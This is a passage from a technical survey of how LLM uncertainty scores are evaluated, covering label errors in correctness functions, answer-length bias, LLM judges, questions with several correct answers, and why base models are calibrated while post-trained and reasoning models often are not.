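How well a threshold works can vary between experiments. ROUGE-L F1 with a threshold of 0.1 reached a kappa of only about 0.46 here, but Ilia and Aziz found it among the three best functions for TriviaQA answers from Llama 3.1 8B.

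A judging model can agree closely with human raters and still give wrong labels, because the raters' instructions were to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge. If the reference is wrong, a careful rater and a good judging model will both give the wrong label, and this counts as agreement when kappa is calculated.

### Random errors in the labels

Label errors do different kinds of damage depending on whether they are related to the uncertainty score. Start with errors that strike at random. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $b$ the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. AUROC compares pairs of one answer marked right and one marked wrong. Three things can happen:

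- Both labels are correct, with probability $ab$. The score ranks the pair properly with probability $A$, the true AUROC.
- Both labels are incorrect, with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$. The pair is really the other way round, so the score appears to rank it properly with probability $1-A$.
- One label is incorrect. The two answers are then both right or both wrong, and the ranking is a coin toss.

Santilli and colleagues add up these cases, and the sum simplifies to

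$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (a+b-1)(A-0.5)$$

If half of the answers are right and 10% of the labels flip at random, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9, and a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter formula, $A(1-2p)+p$ for a flip rate of $p$, which agrees with this result when the classes are balanced.

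Label errors lower the measured AUROC more when the model is more accurate. Suppose 90% of the answers are right and 10% of the labels are again flipped. Out of 1,000 answers, 90 wrong ones keep their label and 90 right ones are marked wrong, so $b$ falls to 0.5 and the measured AUROC to 0.65. A judging model that is accurate enough to label a weak model's answers may therefore be too noisy for a strong model's.

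Random errors in the correctness labels pull every method's score towards 0.5 by the same factor, so on average they don't change the ranking of the methods. The ranking may still change in a single test with a few hundred questions because, as Ielanskyi and colleagues point out, any particular set of random errors can happen to favour one method over another.

Label errors affect calibration more directly. If 10% of the correctness labels are flipped at random, a group of answers with a true accuracy of 0.95 has a measured accuracy of 0.86, and a group with a true accuracy of 0.20 has a measured accuracy of 0.26. A perfectly calibrated score would look overconfident by 0.09 in the first group and underconfident by 0.06 in the second. Adding more questions or sampling more answers would not remove this error.

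### Errors that follow answer length

Label errors do more harm when they share a cause with the uncertainty score, because they can then change which method scores best. Answer length is the clearest example of such a cause. Sequence probability and ROUGE-L F1 both usually fall as an answer gets longer, so a long answer looks uncertain and wrong even when it is correct.

A made-up test shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are 100 short answers and 100 long ones, with half of each group right. A score that simply trusts short answers has a true AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the correctness function marks 40 of the 50 right long answers as wrong and makes no other mistake:

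| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Marked right | 50 | 10 |
| Marked wrong | 50 | 90 |

The worthless score now has an AUROC of 0.74. The AUROC of a perfect score falls from 1 to 0.86, because it gives high confidence to the 40 correct long answers that the function marked wrong.

Santilli and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They tested eight uncertainty methods on TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA with four models of about 7 billion parameters each: Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral. Three methods used the token probabilities of a single answer, three computed an entropy over several sampled answers, and two were classifiers trained on the model's internal activations. The baselines were two dummy scores, the number of tokens and the number of characters.

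The dummy scores were competitive with the real methods when the labels came from word overlap or embeddings, but ranked last when the labels came from judging models. The rankings of sequence probability, perplexity and the classifiers also changed a lot. ROUGE-L recall, AlignScore and the prompted judge were the three labeling functions that agreed best with people, and the order of the methods was more stable across them.

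Rank correlations with answer length explain much of this:

| Confidence score or label | Correlation with length |
|---|---|
| Sequence probability | −0.9 |
| Classifier trained on ROUGE-L labels | −0.7 |
| Classifier trained on the prompted judge's labels | 0.0 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | −0.3 |
| Semantic entropy, not normalised | 0.1 |
| ROUGE-L F1 labels | −0.5 to −0.7 |
| BERTScore labels | −0.7 |
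| ROUGE-L recall labels | 0.0 |
| AlignScore labels | −0.1 |
| Prompted judge's labels | 0.0 |

The two classifiers differ only in their training labels, and the one trained on ROUGE-L labels largely learned to detect long answers.

Length can also carry real information, since a model that doesn't know the answer may ramble. *The Illusion of Progress*, discussed in the previous section, found that simple length measures did well even when a model judged correctness. In tests by Ielanskyi and colleagues, which averaged over several judging models, answer length was among the top three methods in 31% of cases. Semantic entropy was in the top three in 12.5% of cases without length normalisation and 56% with it. A method that uses length may therefore be detecting real uncertainty, but word-overlap labels can't show how much of its success comes from this.

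Other shared causes are harder to spot. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could both raise the uncertainty score and reduce the overlap with the reference. When a model states its own confidence, its writing style might influence both the number it states and the judging model's verdict.

All this gives researchers a way to flatter a favourite method, deliberately or not. Ielanskyi and colleagues searched for the correctness function that made each method look best and counted how often the method then reached the top three:

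| Method | Average over judging models | Most favourable function |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 12.5% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44% |
| Answer length | 31% | 56% |
| Semantic entropy, not normalised | 12.5% | 33% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |

### Judging models and their limits

Santilli and colleagues recommend using a language model to judge whether answers are correct, because such judges agree best with people, hardly depend on answer length and need little or no threshold tuning. They also note that the labels depend on the choice of judge and its prompt, that a judge that works for short factual questions may fail on other tasks, and that running a large model for every label is expensive.

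Using the same model as the judge and as part of the uncertainty method is particularly risky because one mistake can affect both. Suppose the model groups the sampled answers by meaning and also compares the graded answer with the reference. If it wrongly treats two different names as the same person, it can both raise the agreement score and mark a wrong answer as correct, which makes the method look better than it is. Santilli and colleagues think the effect is limited as long as such mistakes are rare.

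Ilia and Aziz tested how much judge errors matter. Four small Llama and Qwen models answered 100 TriviaQA questions and 200 AmbigQA questions, half of them ambiguous, and people labeled the answers. Ilia and Aziz compared seven uncertainty methods under these human labels and under many automatic ones. Methods that needed sampling used ten answers at temperature 1.

The researchers sorted the correctness functions by how well their labels matched the human ones. Their measure was again an F1 score, this time combining the precision and recall of the "right" labels. Functions above 0.7 counted as good, those below 0.3 as bad and the rest as medium. The best methods often lost the most. Three cases from TriviaQA show the range:

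| Model and method | AUROC with human labels | Good functions | Medium functions | Bad functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, stated confidence (best of seven) | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, share of samples that do not contradict the answer (best of seven) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, entropy without grouping (worst of seven) | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

The second method is a close relative of the agreement score. With human labels it ranked first for Qwen2.5 7B, and with medium functions its average rank was sixth. A researcher who used those labels would have discarded the best method available. (For both Llama models on the same questions, it ranked last with human labels.)

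Some of the loss would occur even with random errors. The formula above shrinks the distance from 0.5 by a constant factor, so a method at 0.92 loses more than one at 0.67. Chance also contributes, because an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.04 with 100 answers, and a method that comes first in such a small sample has probably been somewhat lucky. But random errors cannot raise the worst method from 0.67 to 0.96, so the errors must favour that method.

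Ilia and Aziz also found that correctness functions with nearly the same F1 score could rank the methods very differently, even with F1 between 0.8 and 0.9. F1 reflects how many errors a function makes but not which answers it mislabels. Wrongly rejecting answers that a method gave high confidence makes the method look worse, while wrongly rejecting its low-confidence answers makes it look better. They therefore recommend checking a correctness function within the comparison itself, by computing AUROC with both human and automatic labels on a small set of answers.

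Averaging over several judges can make measured performance less noisy. Ielanskyi and colleagues compute a separate AUROC for each combination of judging model and prompt, then average the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the measured performance could reach 0.04, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.08, as large as many of the differences between published methods. Using four judges cut the standard deviation roughly in half, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

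Averaging across judges reduces the errors on which they differ, but not the mistakes they all make, such as trusting a wrong reference answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues also recommend tasks where a program can check the result exactly, such as code with unit tests, though results on such tasks are less informative about factual questions.

### Questions with several correct answers

Ambiguous questions are hard to grade, even for people. In the study by Ilia and Aziz, two raters agreed with a kappa of 0.88 on TriviaQA but 0.75 on the ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. When a question has several correct answers and the reference lists only one, the correctness function marks the others wrong. A model that can produce several correct answers will also switch between them, which lowers the agreement score.

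Incomplete reference answers can hide a flaw in agreement scores. A model that alternates between two correct answers gets a low agreement score. If the reference lacks one of those answers, the model will often be marked wrong, which makes the low score look justified. A test needs complete lists of correct answers to measure the flaw's real effect.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, built MACE, a test of 12,000 questions about awards, political offices, regions, numbers, rivers and languages. Each topic has 500 questions with one correct answer, 500 with two, 500 with four and 500 with six. The facts come mainly from the Wikidata database, and human annotators checked and completed the answer lists.

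The questions follow fixed templates, such as one that asks for a person who received a certain award between two given years. Widening the range of years adds correct answers without changing the wording. This keeps the questions comparable, but they are less varied than those real users ask.

Wang, Ni and colleagues illustrate the problem with two questions about headache drugs. Asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, a model answers acetaminophen in 18 of 20 samples and gives a wrong answer twice. Asked for any over-the-counter headache drug, it answers ibuprofen 12 times, acetaminophen 6 times and something wrong twice. In both cases 18 of the 20 answers are right. The agreement score is 0.9 for the first question and 0.6 for the second. (The paper gives 0.3 for the second question, which is the share of acetaminophen.)

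A model that always chooses evenly among $k$ correct answers has an accuracy of 1 but a true agreement of only $1/k$. Sampling more answers cannot close this gap, because the agreement score estimates the probability of one meaning, while accuracy depends on the total probability of all the correct meanings.

The main experiment sampled 20 answers per question at temperature 1 and measured accuracy on a separate answer at temperature 0. For Llama 3.1 70B, the averages were:

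| Correct answers per question | Accuracy | Agreement score | Agreement minus accuracy | Stated confidence | p(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.480 | 0.513 | +0.033 | 0.948 | 0.792 |
| 2 | 0.554 | 0.489 | −0.065 | 0.947 | 0.790 |
| 4 | 0.599 | 0.402 | −0.197 | 0.931 | 0.768 |
| 6 | 0.617 | 0.359 | −0.258 | 0.923 | 0.754 |

When a question has more correct answers, accuracy rises because there are more ways to be right, but agreement falls. The agreement score therefore goes from slightly overconfident to strongly underconfident. With six correct answers, its ECE must be at least about 0.26, the gap between average accuracy and average agreement. Sampling few answers doesn't cause this underconfidence, because it raises the agreement score on average.

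The other two scores start far too high and change little, so the rise in accuracy brings them closer to the actual accuracy. For stated confidence, overconfidence falls from 0.47 to 0.31. Because the model gives almost the same number for every question, this drop doesn't show that it has become better at judging its answers.

The number of correct answers affects larger models more. When it rose from one to six, mean agreement fell by 0.154 for Llama 3.1 70B and by 0.056 for the 8B model. Wang, Ni and colleagues suggest that a larger model knows more of the correct answers, so it has more to choose from. In support, they show that larger models produced more meaning classes with substantial probability. They also report that confidence tends to be lower when there are more such classes, but this is weaker evidence, because spreading the answers over more classes almost automatically lowers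 the share of the largest one. If the explanation is right, today's stronger models should be affected at least as much.

GPT-4o both grouped the sampled answers and marked them right or wrong, a double role that Santilli and colleagues warn about. It was also one of the nine models tested, so it graded its own answers as well as those of the other models. In a check of 300 decisions, GPT-4o agreed closely with human judgments (kappa of 0.92), so large errors are unlikely.

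### Adding up the probabilities

As a remedy, Wang, Ni and colleagues propose semantic confidence aggregation. It adds up the sequence probabilities of all the sampled answers instead of looking only at the most frequent one. An optional threshold leaves out meaning classes with a low total, but it made almost no difference, so the method needs no grouping by meaning. On Llama 3.1 70B, the AUROC values were:

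| Method | One correct answer | One or two | One, two or four | One, two, four or six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed probabilities | 0.805 | 0.812 | 0.791 | 0.767 |
| Agreement score | 0.802 | 0.803 | 0.781 | 0.753 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.758 | 0.725 |
| p(True) | 0.729 | 0.701 | 0.676 | 0.667 |

The gain over the agreement score is small, 0.014 on the full mixture, and the new score also gets worse as the mixture widens. The formula suggests why. An answer with probability $p(s)$ turns up about $n\,p(s)$ times in $n$ samples and adds $p(s)$ each time, so the expected total is

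$$n\sum_s p(s)^2$$

This total still falls when the model divides its probability among several correct answers. In the headache example, if each answer has only one wording, each answer's probability equals its share of the samples, and the two wrong answers differ, the total is 16.3 for the Tylenol question and 9.1 for the open one, although the model is right equally often. The small improvement may come from the finer scale and the extra information in the token probabilities rather than from solving the original problem.

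The totals also show that the new score can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability. Like semantic entropy, it can only rank answers until someone fits a conversion to probabilities, although Wang, Ni and colleagues describe their AUROC results as calibration.

The method also needs token probabilities, which many providers withhold. A version that used only the share of answers in each meaning class did worse than the plain agreement score on the full mixture, with an AUROC of 0.730 even after tuning its threshold, so the method offers no improvement for users who see only the text of the answers. On 500 questions from NQ-Open, the agreement score also did better than the summed probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.780 against 0.756.

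Another option is to have the model check a finished answer, so that it doesn't have to choose among alternatives. For Qwen2.5 32B, the score from this check, p(True), had an AUROC of 0.770 on the full mixture, compared with 0.713 for the agreement score. For Llama 3.1 70B, the agreement score had the higher AUROC, so the better choice depends on the model.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, change what counts as an answer. They treat each response as a set. For the question of which ocean borders the USA, one response may contain only the Pacific and another both the Pacific and the Atlantic. The final answer includes every item that appears in at least half of the responses, and the uncertainty is

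$$R = \sum_k \min(p_k,\, 1-p_k)$$

where $p_k$ is the share of responses that include item $k$. This is the expected number of items on which the final answer and a random response differ. Suppose seven of ten responses name both oceans, two name only the Pacific and one names only the Atlantic. The Pacific then appears in nine responses and the Atlantic in eight, so the final answer names both and $R$ is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. For questions with a single answer, the same approach, with any mismatch counted as one error, gives exactly one minus the agreement score.

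Sets help only if the model lists the correct answers in one response. If the prompt is for one ocean and the model outputs "Pacific" in six samples and "Atlantic" in four, $R$ is 0.8 and the model looks very uncertain, although every answer is correct. A user who expects several correct answers would do better to ask for all of them.

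## Base and post-trained models tested with fifty answers per question

The badly overconfident models described so far, such as gpt-4.1, had all gone through post-training, which trains a model to follow instructions, satisfy human raters or solve tasks. A base model has had only the first stage of training, learning to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple found that when base models give short answers, their agreement scores closely match their accuracy, without being trained for this. Their proposed explanation implies that the match can fail after post-training or when the model reasons before it answers.

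### The experiment and its error measure

The group ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. Two of the four datasets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, contain factual questions. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mainly competition-level math problems. Each prompt specified one of three answer styles: a single word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, written reasoning followed by an answer. It also included five example questions with answers in that style.

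The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and computed the agreement score from them. They used up to 10,000 questions per dataset, so a single evaluation could require 500,000 answers.

To avoid the arbitrary bins of ordinary ECE, they measured smooth calibration error (smECE), which spreads each question over nearby confidence levels:

$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_\sigma(t, c_i)\,(y_i - c_i)\right| dt$$

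As in the Brier score, $c_i$ is a question's confidence and $y_i$ is its label. $K_\sigma(t, c_i)$ is a bell curve of width $\sigma$ centred on $c_i$, with any part outside the range 0 to 1 folded back into it. At each confidence level $t$, the formula averages the differences between label and confidence, giving the most weight to questions with confidence near $t$. It then adds up the absolute values of these averages over all levels.

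Suppose half of the questions have confidence 0.69 and accuracy 0.79, and the other half have confidence 0.71 and accuracy 0.61. Ordinary ECE is 0.10 if a bin ends at 0.70, but 0 if one bin holds both groups. smECE has no bin edges, but it depends on the width of the smoothing curve. It is 0.016 with $\sigma = 0.05$, the width used in the experiment, and would be smaller with a wider curve because more of the two groups' opposite errors would cancel. If a model is overconfident at every level, smECE and ECE both equal mean confidence minus accuracy.

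### Why next-token training might calibrate answers

The proposed explanation starts from the loss that training minimises. For each training text, this cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that text. Suppose that on some group of questions the model gives its favourite answer with probability 0.7, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Scaling down every wording of the favourite answer until its total is 0.6, and scaling up everything else to match, changes the average loss by

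$$-\left(0.6\,\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\,\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}\right) = -0.023 \text{ nats per question.}$$

Correcting miscalibration is therefore an easy way to lower the loss. The argument that base models are already calibrated has three steps, and only the first has a complete proof.

Nakkiran and colleagues first consider adjustments that multiply the probability of every wording of the favourite answer by $e^{\tau(c)}$, where $\tau(c)$ depends only on the confidence $c$, and then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment lowers its loss. For a very small adjustment, the loss changes in proportion to the average of $\tau(c)(c - y)$. This average is zero for every $\tau$ if the model is calibrated, but if the model is miscalibrated, some $\tau$ makes the average negative and so lowers the loss. Larger adjustments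 can't help a calibrated model either, because the loss is convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction.

The proof also has an approximate version, in which a nearly optimal model is nearly calibrated. However, the possible reduction in loss shrinks with roughly the square of the calibration gap. Correcting a gap of 0.01 instead of 0.10 would lower the loss by only about 0.0002 nats, so training does very little to correct such small errors.

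The second step assumes that a base model has already made any improvement that is easy for it to learn. Earlier theory partly supports this by showing that minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks leaves little to gain from a set of adjustments that small networks can represent. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves a related result for recurrent networks, an older design than the one behind current language models. Minimising next-token loss can make such a model's text statistically indistinguishable from the training text over stretches of several tokens. Neither result proves that a particular language model is calibrated on trivia questions.

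The third step asks when the adjustment is easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so it has to start adjusting at the first token, before the answer is on the page. Let $g$ be the probability that the finished answer will be the favourite one if the model writes a given token next. The adjustment multiplies that token's probability by

$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g$$

and then rescales. Suppose the favourite answer is Melbourne, with probability 0.7, and the target is 0.6, which requires $e^\tau = 0.643$:

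| First token | Old probability | Chance of ending in Melbourne ($g$) | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Melbourne" | 0.40 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.343 |
| "It" | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.732 | 0.390 |
| "Sydney" | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.267 |

To reduce the probability of "It" by the right amount, the model must estimate how often its sentences that begin with "It" end in "Melbourne". Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit added to the model could make the adjustment if it had these values, but they don't prove that training would find this circuit.

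The conjecture is that a base model will be calibrated if it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it generates one, even if it can't identify the correct answer.

### Base models with short answers

The first prediction is that base models are calibrated when they answer in a phrase or a sentence, and nearly all of them were. On OpenMathInstruct, for instance, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had an smECE between 0.017 and 0.031 in these two styles. Calibration was about equally good in both, even though sentences allow many more wordings than phrases.

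Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and across base models with short answers, accuracy and calibration error were uncorrelated. A weak model can be well calibrated if its answers vary on the questions it tends to get wrong. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that larger base models were better calibrated, but they measured the probability of a single token such as "A" or "B". The fifty-answer test also used accuracy only as a stand-in for scale, because the developers of many models don't publish how much data and computing power they used.

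The result looks surprising because image classifiers are often overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Developers of language models monitor the loss on text held out from training and stop before it rises, whereas classifier developers care about the number of errors and may keep training while the held-out loss gets worse. The classifier then loses the optimality that the argument relies on.

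A calibrated base model can still repeat the same wrong answer fifty times. Calibration only requires this to be rare among its unanimous answers.

### What post-training changes

Training on rewards can favour a different answer distribution from training on cross-entropy. Suppose that, among questions the model cannot tell apart, its first choice is right 60% of the time and its second choice 40%. If the model gives its first choice with probability $q$ and its second choice otherwise, and each right answer earns 1 point, its average reward is $0.6q + 0.4(1-q)$. This is highest at $q = 1$, while cross-entropy loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$. A model trained only for this reward should always give its first choice, so its agreement score will be 1 and its accuracy 0.6.

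The second prediction is that post-training can break calibration, though the theory doesn't imply that it must. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and these were usually overconfident.

The clearest comparison uses three versions of one model, starting with the base model, Mistral-7B-v0.1. The first Zephyr version had supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers with the same cross-entropy loss as the base model. The second also had direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, but the comparison covers only one model family at one size. In their preprint's abstract, Nakkiran and colleagues attributed the damage to "RL instruction-tuning" (RL is reinforcement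 learning). In the version accepted at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they refer more broadly to instruction-tuning procedures.

Some of the largest errors in the experiment may instead come from a formatting fault. On OpenMathInstruct, the post-trained versions of the three Qwen3 models had an smECE of about 0.5 in one of the short styles and about 0.95 in the other. An error of 0.95 requires the sampled answers to agree almost completely and almost always be wrong. A formatting fault seems more likely than the models repeating one wrong number on nearly every problem. Qwen3 models can open a reply with a short marker, on its own line, that announces reasoning. The researchers removed unwanted reasoning from the one-phrase answers by discarding those whose first line was longer than 15 characters, and such a marker would pass that filter. If the program then read the marker as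 the answer, all fifty samples would agree and all would be wrong.

Independent evidence that post-training harms calibration comes from Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They compared base and post-trained versions of six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They also separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model. The averages over the six models were:

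| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.06 |
| Post-trained, without chat template | 71.8% | 0.19 |
| Post-trained, with chat template | 72.9% | 0.22 |

Most of the damage to calibration therefore came from post-training. Confidence was the probability the model gave each answer letter, and the ECE covered all four options, not only the chosen one. For a one-letter answer, that probability is also the share of answers the letter would make up with unlimited samples at temperature 1. The result is therefore directly relevant to agreement scores, and sampling noise cannot explain it.

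*BaseCal* (2026) uses the base model's better calibration to estimate the confidence of a post-trained model. It trains a small component that converts the post-trained model's internal state back into that of its base model, then reads the confidence from the base model's output layer. On five datasets and three model families, the method reduced ECE by an average of 42.9% compared with the best alternatives that also needed no labelled answers. It requires access to the weights of both models, which rules out most commercial ones.

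### Reasoning before the answer

When a model works through a mathematics problem in writing, it usually cannot predict the final answer before it starts. The third step of the argument then fails, so Nakkiran and colleagues predicted that reasoning could make even base models poorly calibrated.

For the three Qwen3 base models above, smECE on OpenMathInstruct rose from about 0.02 with short answers to between 0.20 and 0.23 with reasoning. The models were calibrated on the same dataset when they answered immediately, so mathematics itself did not cause the increase.

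Base models that reasoned were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most frequent answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 60% chance of reaching the right number, and the other attempts produce many different wrong numbers because of arithmetic slips. With fifty answers, the right number is almost certainly the most frequent, so accuracy is close to 1 while the agreement score stays near 0.6.

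The agreement score is also too low with a small sample. If every slip leads to a different number, the right answer wins a vote among five answers about 93% of the time, with ties broken at random, but the average agreement score is still 0.60. A user who discarded every answer with a score below 0.8 would throw away many correct ones. This underconfidence depends on the wrong answers being scattered, however. If all the slips led to the same wrong number and had a combined probability of 0.6, that number would win the vote and the agreement score would be too high.

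Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct problems. An overconfident model's calibration error can be at most one minus its accuracy, a limit it reaches when it always gives the same answer to a question and so has a confidence of 1. Apart from this limit, more accurate models were not noticeably better calibrated. Among underconfident models, the error tended to fall as accuracy approached 100%, but the researchers were unsure whether this pattern is robust.

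### Testing whether a model can predict its answers

The theory can be tested directly without correctness labels. Nakkiran and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a model whose own weights stay fixed, to output the model's final answer straight from the question. They trained it on the model's own fifty answers to each question, reduced to their final values. For a model that reasons, the adapter had to predict the final answer without generating the reasoning.

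If the model answers Melbourne 70% of the time and Sydney 30%, a perfect adapter does the same. The researchers measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_k \pi_k \ln \frac{\pi_k}{q_k}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of answer $k$ in the model's own distribution and $q_k$ is the probability the adapter gives it. An adapter that gave each city a probability of 0.5 would have a divergence of 0.08, and a perfect one would have 0. Over many questions, the divergence equals the adapter's average loss minus the model's semantic entropy, which makes it easy to compute.

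The test used five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in all three answer styles on GSM8K. The original model was well calibrated where the adapter predicted the answers well. The models had both high divergence and high calibration error when they reasoned, and so did the smallest model when it answered in sentences. Without this last case, which did not involve reasoning, the correlation might reflect only some other difference between reasoning and short answers.

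Fifteen results from one model family on one dataset are still limited evidence, and the adapter test cannot establish cause. The test also simplifies the theory by checking whether the model can predict its answers only before the first token, not at every later token, and by requiring the whole distribution when the theorem needs only the probability of the most likely answer.

In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether a simpler signal, available before the reasoning starts, predicts which problems a majority vote will solve. The signal is how strongly the model favours a few candidates for its first token. They compared a post-trained Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters to three versions of it trained further on the same pool of mathematics problems. The signal's AUROC was 0.59 for the original model, 0.53 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.32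 after reinforcement learning, where stronger concentration went with failure. A third method, in which a larger model supplied target probabilities for text written by the smaller one, raised the AUROC to 0.64. A model's ability to predict its own success thus seems to depend on the kind of post-training, although the first token of a solution may reflect style more than the difficulty of the problem.

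### Later evidence on reasoning models

Reasoning doesn't always make calibration worse. Ding found that asking gpt-4.1-mini to reason step by step on GPQA Diamond lowered its ECE from 0.30 to 0.22. Accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.58 while mean agreement barely changed, from 0.80 to 0.79, which narrowed the gap between them. The theory did not predict good calibration for this model even without reasoning, because it was post-trained and already overconfident.

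Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, studied what happens to the wrong answers. Qwen3 models can reason or answer directly with the same weights, so Althoubi could switch reasoning on and off without changing anything else about the model. The experiment used the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions on five benchmarks, with eight answers per problem at temperature 0.6. For each problem with at least two wrong answers, it measured the chance that two of them, picked at random, were the same:

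$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n_w(n_w - 1)}$$

where $n_w$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ is the number that give the particular wrong answer $a$. If five answers are wrong, and three of them give one number while the other two give different numbers, $C$ is 6/20, or 0.3.

Reasoning raised the average of $C$ in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond. The problems a model gets wrong with reasoning tend to be harder, which could explain the increase. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. Reasoning again raised $C$ in all nine comparisons with enough problems.

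When wrong answers coincide, the agreement score is high when it should be low. But reasoning also made errors rarer, reducing the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right from 37% to 14%. Althoubi did not measure the calibration of the agreement score, and either effect could be larger. Together, they could explain why reasoning models are underconfident on easy problems, where errors are few and scattered, and overconfident on hard ones, where errors coincide.

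*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* presents the most direct challenge. It sampled ten long, reasoned answers per prompt and found that agreement scores were well calibrated across post-trained and reasoning models on seven datasets, including GSM8K and GPQA. This seems to contradict the second and third predictions, but the two experiments differ in important ways. For multiple-choice questions, the benchmark presented each option in a separate prompt and had the model judge whether it was correct. With only two possible verdicts, wrong answers cannot be spread over many alternatives, and many wrong options may be easy to reject.

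Its summary measure was also easier to score well on. It was the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, with every non-empty bin counting equally, so a model that was overconfident by 0.2 at every level would still score a perfect 1. The calibration plots also showed good alignment, so the choice of measure can't explain the whole result. Because base models struggled with long answers, the benchmark left them out of this part and can't show whether post-training had made the agreement scores worse.

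### How far the results reach

Strictly, the theory applies only to questions drawn from the same distribution as the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that ordinary trivia and mathematics problems are close enough. They expect failures on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, because a model trained on text that repeats a misconception can learn to give the wrong answer consistently. Results on four datasets can't show how often users ask such questions.

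The labels on the factual datasets should also be read with some caution, because Qwen3-14B both grouped the sampled answers and decided whether the most frequent one matched the reference.

The favourable result is for base models giving short answers, but most people use post-trained models, often with reasoning. The theory does not guarantee that these models are calibrated, so their calibration has to be measured. The next section reports measurements for five commercial models. Lowering the temperature can increase agreement among sampled answers when a model is underconfident, but the theory applies to the model's unaltered probabilities at temperature 1.

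Few applications can practically sample fifty answers per question, and the calibration found here would be hard to see with fewer. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is tested on one fixed answer per question, whose true share is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Sampling noise alone then produces an ECE of about 0.01 with fifty answers, 0.05 with ten and 0.09 with five. The two-option example in the first section gave higher figures because every question had the same true share. Sampling noise in a ten-answer test would hide an actual calibration error of 0.02, which is typical of the Qwen3 base models.

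## Five commercial models and the bias of the most frequent answer

In October 2024, OpenAI published an early test of agreement scores on commercial models. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions, each written to have a single indisputable answer. They asked four OpenAI models each question 100 times at temperature 1, used the share of the most frequent answer as the model's confidence in that answer, and sorted the questions into 30 equal-sized bins. Accuracy rose with this share for every model, and the two were roughly equal for o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models. All four models were overconfident when they stated their confidence as a percentage.

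Two features of the test make the good result for o1-preview hard to interpret. The program grouped only identical strings, which lowers the agreement score and can hide overconfidence. The choice of questions can instead make a calibrated model look overconfident, because the question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. Suppose a calibrated model has a confidence of 0.7 on 100 questions and gets 70 right. If the writers throw out half of the questions it got right, its accuracy on the rest is 35 out of 65, or 54%, which is below its confidence.

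Wang and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 with models from five companies and two further benchmarks, grouping answers by meaning. They also measured the error in the agreement score that comes from how it is calculated, which is present even when the grouping and labels are perfect.

### Why the largest share is too high

Suppose a model answers Melbourne half of the time and Sydney the other half. Two sampled answers match half of the time, which gives an agreement score of 1, and differ half of the time, which gives 0.5. The average score is 0.75, higher than the true share of 0.5, because no score can fall below 0.5 to offset the scores of 1.

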